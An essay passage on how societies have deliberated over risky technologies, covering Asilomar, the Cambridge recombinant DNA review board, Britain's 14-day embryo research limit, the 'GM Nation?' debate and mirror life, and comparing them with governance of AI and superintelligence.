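Biologists had the atomic bomb in mind when they began to worry about genetic engineering. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned him to object and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment. Unlike the physicists of 1942, who had to keep their fears secret, he could discuss his with anybody, and within five years a city council was arguing about the technique.

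### The scientists' pause and Asilomar

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how they responded to the danger. Donald Fredrickson is not a neutral witness, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its first full rules for the technique.

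In June 1973, participants at a scientific conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. In a report published on 18 July, the group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the risks or found a way to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year.

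That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of about 150 scientists, 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists, three lawyers and a medical ethicist also attended, according to Leber's *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025). The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

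The scientists matched the level of protection to the hazard of each type of experiment. Physical containment meant barriers such as airlocks and protective clothing, which the NIH later graded from P1, the least strict, to P4. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner argued for, meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, an overwhelming majority voted for Brenner's proposition that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". The organisers' full statement then passed with four or five votes against. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, and the NIH published full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

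Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that nobody would have known how to use it. The same objection might have applied to the biologists of 1974, who knew little about the hazards that worried them. Yet during a halt of about seven months, they wrote three technical reports and tested how readily a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* passed on its genes, and at the meeting one group sketched a safer virus overnight. Their halt covered only two kinds of experiment, however, and no company was losing money while they waited.

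Some scientists objected to the process. Science for the People, a left-wing group of researchers, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely by themselves. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a way to take part. The participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed the letter. That evening, lawyers told them about liability for accidents and the government agencies that might take over. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

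Critics also say that Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. Scheffler (2025) writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the conference considered under what conditions research should go ahead, not whether it should. The participants treated the danger as an accidental leak from a laboratory, which made laboratory scientists the natural people to manage it. The Harvard geneticist George Church has complained that the debate of those years ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

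Defenders reply that the scientists restricted themselves when nobody required it, and put their own freedom at risk by doing so. Fredrickson calls the agreement difficult and commendable, and warns against judging it with hindsight. Berg later defended the narrow agenda by saying that safety was urgent, while other questions could wait until the technique was closer to use in people. These arguments are a good answer to the charge of bad faith. They also partly answer the charge of narrowness, since three days would not have settled the ethics of altering human genes, but they do not explain why the public had no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable. Baltimore had seen this difficulty before the conference, when he told colleagues at MIT in November 1974 that "we're stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest."

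### Nine residents of Cambridge

The question reached the public because Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard used a local newspaper's classified section to announce a public meeting about the construction, but the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and in June 1976 a weekly paper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a hearing, which took place on 23 June, the day the NIH published its guidelines.

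Vellucci asked why such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He remembered waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and he wanted to know what Harvard would put down the drains. His questions turned a matter of national research policy into a public health matter, over which the city had legal power.

After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium, later extended by three more. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, says the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, though some later histories describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. The council also ordered the creation of a review board.

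The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the Cambridge city council dated 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, writing that the problem had arisen because scientists disagreed and that it would be hard to find any who had not already made up their minds.

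Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, a former city councillor and a neighbourhood campaigner. The board was not entirely a lay body. Its chairman was the city's health commissioner, another member specialised in infectious diseases, and a third, Sheldon Krimsky, ran a policy programme at Tufts University. None of the nine worked on recombinant DNA, and Sullivan did not choose them by lot.

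The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. That is roughly three times the hours available to EPFL's four-day assembly on AI. The members questioned experts from both sides and could recommend that the city forbid the research. In a report dated 21 December 1976, they unanimously recommended allowing it under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. They considered the philosophical issues of genetic engineering outside the board's remit, but wrote that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle the balance of risks and benefits. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

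The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) on 7 February by nine votes to none. It went beyond the federal guidelines in several ways:

- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff and write a manual of procedures for the city to review.
- Every institution's biohazards committee needed a member from the community.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms as well as physical barriers.
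- Institutions had to try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in their workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses.
- Nobody could carry out experiments in the highest category of hazard.

Violators faced a fine of 200 dollars a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

This episode comes closest of any in the history of genetic engineering to passing all four tests of deliberation. Residents had time to learn about the issue, they could say no, and elected representatives turned their advice into law. The scientists also disliked parts of the law, which suggests they had not written it. David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city forbade work the NIH allowed.

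But the ordinance applied only inside Cambridge. Harvard biologists borrowed space at MIT, which already had a P3 laboratory, or went to Cold Spring Harbor. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared delay at home and did some of his gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a biological warfare research centre in England. People who oppose an American halt to AI development expect similar evasion on a larger scale.

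In 1978 another ordinance accidentally repealed the rules, and by the following year the city's biohazards committee had too few members to function. According to Scheffler, the company Biogen helped to revive the rules when it wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980. Companies found that the lack of rules in neighbouring cities made things worse for them. Residents of Somerville objected so strongly to a laboratory planned by the Genetics Institute that the company gave up on the site. Cambridge passed a new ordinance in 1981, with only Vellucci voting against it. The next year, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Vellucci had feared this sort of accident, but the company assured the public that the organism was harmless, and its president went to take samples from the sewers.

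An opinion piece in the Observer (2026) presents the Cambridge board as a model for AI, saying that the residents weighed "an existential risk" and that the resulting rules built the biotechnology industry around Kendall Square. The first claim overstates the board's task, which was to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The second has some evidence behind it, since a Biogen executive preferred Cambridge partly because the battle over regulation there "has been fought". But the company's scientific advisers also insisted on being near MIT or Harvard, so the rules removed an uncertainty in a place where the company already wanted to be.

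Leber argues that historians have turned Cambridge into a myth. Krimsky wrote a standard history of the controversy after serving on the board, and many other authors relied on an unusually detailed archive of the local dispute at MIT. The new Harvard laboratory never hosted a P3 experiment. By the time it was ready, the NIH had relaxed its guidelines, and the biologist who had asked for the laboratory could do his work in an ordinary one. The concern therefore looks excessive in retrospect, although nobody could have known that in 1976. Scientists did not dismiss the main danger, that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* might start causing epidemics, until 1977. They had lost some months of work by being careful, and the city could loosen its rules when the evidence improved.

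### Fourteen days

British politicians began to consider embryo research after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978. IVF produces embryos outside the body, often more than doctors can implant, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. In July 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry, whose sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and one embryologist, Anne McLaren. The committee took evidence from organisations and the public and reported in July 1984.

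The committee could not agree on when an embryo becomes a person, and Warnock steered it towards the question of how people ought to treat embryos. She wrote in her foreword that most people wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", even if they disagreed about where to put them. The committee recommended allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks out the future body. An embryo can split into twins before then but normally not afterwards, so one can argue that no individual exists until the streak forms. A limit in days was also easier to check than one based on development, because an inspector could count the days since fertilisation.

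The members disagreed, and the published report included their dissents. Three opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos specially for research, so only nine of the sixteen supported the report on that point.

Parliament was at first more hostile to embryo research than the committee. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have ended the research, but the bill's opponents used up the time available for it. When the government eventually introduced its own bill, it offered Parliament two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it up to 14 days, and let members vote according to conscience. On 23 April 1990 the House of Commons chose to allow research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made unlicensed research a crime and created a regulator, the Human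 Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, most of whose members must be neither doctors nor embryo researchers.

People who want society to deliberate about new technology often cite this history as a success. A mixed committee heard evidence and gave its reasons, the country argued for six years, and in 1990 an elected parliament chose between permitting embryo research and prohibiting it. No legislature has yet voted on that choice for superintelligence. The law also lasted. Opponents could see where the limit was, and scientists knew that work within it was legal.

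Opponents of embryo research dispute that the fourteen-day limit was a fair compromise. They believe that a human life begins at fertilisation, so in their view allowing research on embryos up to fourteen days old concedes everything that matters. They could also point out that ministers chose the committee and that the electorate never voted on the question.

The sociologist Michael Mulkay raised a different doubt in *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997), which traced how supporters of research organised after their defeat in 1985. Scientists and patients lobbied MPs and promised treatments for inherited disease. Some began to call the embryo a "pre-embryo" during its first 14 days, which opponents saw as a way to win the argument by renaming the embryo. Four days before the decisive vote, a London team published the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid inherited disease.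 MPs who changed their minds may have learned something, responded to a well-timed campaign, or both. Lobbying is compatible with deliberation by Gutmann and Thompson's standard if the other side can answer it, and the opponents of research had newspapers, churches and many MPs to speak for them.

The 14-day limit was also easy to accept because no laboratory in 1984 could keep a human embryo alive for that long, and none came close until 2016. Once scientists could reach the limit, many wanted to extend it, and in 2024 the regulator proposed 28 days. The limit has held so far because Parliament would have to change the law. But for its first 25 years it prevented almost no research that scientists were able to do, and it is harder to know whether a society would keep a limit that made it give up something every year.

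### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government tried to consult the whole country about genetically modified (GM) crops. Farmers in North America had been growing them since the 1990s, but nobody grew them commercially in Britain, where supermarkets had mostly dropped GM ingredients after a public outcry. The government paid for a national debate, run by an independent board, and promised to take the findings into account. The debate's official aim, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to tell ministers the range of public views, "particularly at the grass roots level".

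The public part of "GM Nation?" lasted about six weeks, in June and July. Anyone could attend a meeting, read the booklet or visit the website, and fill in a feedback form. Organisers and volunteers held several hundred meetings. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reports that 36,557 people returned the form, or about one in 1,600 inhabitants. Fifty-four per cent of them never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 86 per cent were not happy to eat GM food. Only 2 per cent found the crops acceptable in any circumstances.

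The organisers expected people with strong opinions to be the most likely to come. As a check, they recruited ten small groups, 77 people in all, and left out anyone who knew much about the controversy or was heavily involved in it. Each group met at the beginning of the debate and again at the end, according to the Open University. These participants started out less hostile to GM crops than the people who filled in forms, but the organisers reported that they grew more worried as they learned more. The organisers concluded that no silent majority favoured GM crops.

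A team of academics who evaluated the debate were less sure, and commissioned their own survey. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that interviewers visited a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between July and September. Eighty-five per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health. But 45 per cent agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers, and 56 per cent that they could benefit people in developing countries. Thirty-six per cent opposed GM food overall, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

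The survey and the feedback forms asked different questions, so the gap between 36 and 86 per cent doesn't measure bias exactly, but it is too wide to come from wording alone. Most of the country was undecided or saw both sides, while the people who volunteered were overwhelmingly against. The same would probably happen if a government invited everyone to an open debate on superintelligence.

Marchant and Askland (2003), in *GM Foods*, concluded that most methods of public participation involve either a few people, usually from interest groups, or many people with no guarantee that they are informed. "GM Nation?" was meant to avoid this trade-off by running a large open debate alongside ten small groups. But the groups had only 77 members in total, too few to represent the country, and met only twice, which gave them little time. The scientific and economic reviews that should have informed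 the debate came out only as it was ending, and the results of large field trials followed in October. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who led the evaluation, still judged that the debate had produced widespread interest and considered discussion.

Its effect on policy is hard to isolate. In March 2004 the government refused to allow GM beet and oilseed rape, because field trials showed that the weedkillers used with them did more harm to wildlife than conventional methods. It approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions. The manufacturer withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and British farmers have not grown GM crops commercially since. Opponents got the result they wanted, but mainly because of the field trials, the caution of supermarkets and the manufacturer's commercial decision. European law allowed the government to refuse a crop because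 of evidence of harm, but not because of public opposition, even if that opposition was unanimous.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. No whole mirror bacterium exists, but one could be dangerous for the same reason. Immune systems recognise germs by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror bacterium. The predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either.

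In December 2024 an international group of scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US government had awarded nearly four million dollars in 2019 for research aimed at building mirror cells. It also reported the scientists' view that existing technology could not produce a mirror cell.

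One objection to the warning is that a mirror bacterium would starve, since most of the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness. The scientists answer that some nutrients have no handedness, that the lack of predators could make up for scarce food, and that somebody could engineer the bacterium to eat ordinary nutrients. Nobody can test this directly without making a mirror bacterium, which is what the scientists want to prevent.

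By 2026 the discussion had reached official bodies but had produced no binding rule. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records an American workshop on the risks, benefits and possible controls. A fund set up to follow up the warning had requested the workshop, so people who already wanted restraint chose its subject. In March the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", BBC Science Focus reported. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that the United States should work with China from the start, because the materials are available around the world and secrecy would make others suspicious without stopping them from building mirror life. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 31 July 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

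The people who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. If they are right, scientists stopped before the capability existed, which Collingridge thought difficult because the harm is hard to foresee at that stage. This is a counterexample to the claim that people always build what they can. It is weaker evidence against the race argument, because there was hardly a race. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and scientists can still pursue most of the benefits by making mirror molecules one at a time. Nearly everyone who weighed the matter was a scientist or an official, so a society can apparently avoid a danger without public deliberation.

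### The cases side by side

The table applies the four tests to these cases, to the nuclear decisions and to AI.

| Case | Who took part | How well informed | Could they choose to stop? | Binding? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | A few officials and scientists, in secret | Experts well, the public not at all | Scientists without a vote proposed alternatives to using it on a city | Yes, by presidential order | Before first use |
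| Nuclear power, Austria, 1978 | All voters | Public debates between experts | Yes | Yes, parliament banned it | Plant built but not running |
| Nuclear power, Sweden, 1980 | All voters | National campaign | Only by phasing it out | No, advisory | Six reactors running |
| Recombinant DNA, Asilomar, 1975 | About 150 scientists, by invitation | Well, on laboratory safety | They had paused, but met to decide how to resume | Yes, for federally funded work | Before any commercial use |
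| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, 1976–77 | Nine appointed residents, then the council | 75 hours of testimony | Yes, within the city | Yes | Before Harvard's laboratory opened |
| Embryo research, 1982–90 | Sixteen appointed members, then Parliament | Two years of evidence, six of public argument | Yes | Yes | After the first IVF births, long before anyone could reach 14 days |
| GM crops, Britain, 2003 | Thousands of volunteers and 77 recruited people | Unevenly | They could say so, but ministers needed evidence of harm | No | After use abroad, before commercial growing at home |
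| Mirror life, 2024–26 | Scientists and some officials | Experts well, the public hardly at all | Yes, this was the main proposal | No | Before anyone could make it |
| AI, 2023–26 | Companies, legislators, small forums | Unevenly | Rarely, and no legislature has voted on it | Some safety laws, none that stops development | AI in wide use, superintelligence not yet built |

Only Austria, Cambridge and the British Parliament had a real option to stop and made a binding decision. Each was deciding on an activity in a known place under its own laws. Two of the three chose to go ahead, so offering the option to stop does not guarantee a ban.

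These cases are a poor guide to how societies usually treat technology, because historians and campaigners remember them for being unusual. Television, plastic packaging, leaded petrol and social media reached most homes without anything like the Cambridge board, and looking only at those would suggest that societies never deliberate beforehand. The cases here can show that deliberating beforehand is possible and what helped, but not how often it happens. AI has also had a great deal of public discussion by the standard of most inventions, which weakens the complaint that it has had uniquely little. However, AI's makers have warned that it might kill everyone, which the makers of most inventions have not done.

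Hindsight also distorts the comparison. The Cambridge board looks wise for allowing engineered bacteria because they caused no epidemic, but a board with the same evidence and worse luck would have a terrible reputation. We can learn little from the Cambridge board's success about how well nine residents can judge a danger that turns out to be real. We cannot tell from past alarms about extinction whether the risks were tiny or people were lucky, because anyone studying those alarms will find that humanity survived them all.

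AI also differs from these technologies in ways that make deliberation harder. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that nobody had yet put the new techniques to practical use. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold money, but it had no such power over companies. Congress debated more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978 and passed none, and commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of the technique's use. The scientists thus restrained themselves in the short period before investors arrived, whereas the leading AI companies already had billions of dollars at stake when the public first heard calls for a pause.

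They also work faster. Britain took eight years after Warnock's appointment to pass a law, but embryology advanced slowly enough that the delay didn't matter. If superintelligence is as close as Amodei thinks, a similar inquiry starting now would report after the decision had been made. The Cambridge board needed only about five months, which would be fast enough even on his timetable. But the city had halted the experiments while the board sat, so they could not go ahead before it gave its opinion.

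The last difference is how easily the technology spreads. Biologists shared their new enzymes freely, and Gilbert took his experiments to England, but each laboratory still needed trained people, equipment and a building that an inspector could visit. The health commissioner of Cambridge could close a laboratory that broke the rules and be fairly sure that the work inside had stopped. If a city closed a data centre today, its residents could keep using the same model from a data centre elsewhere.
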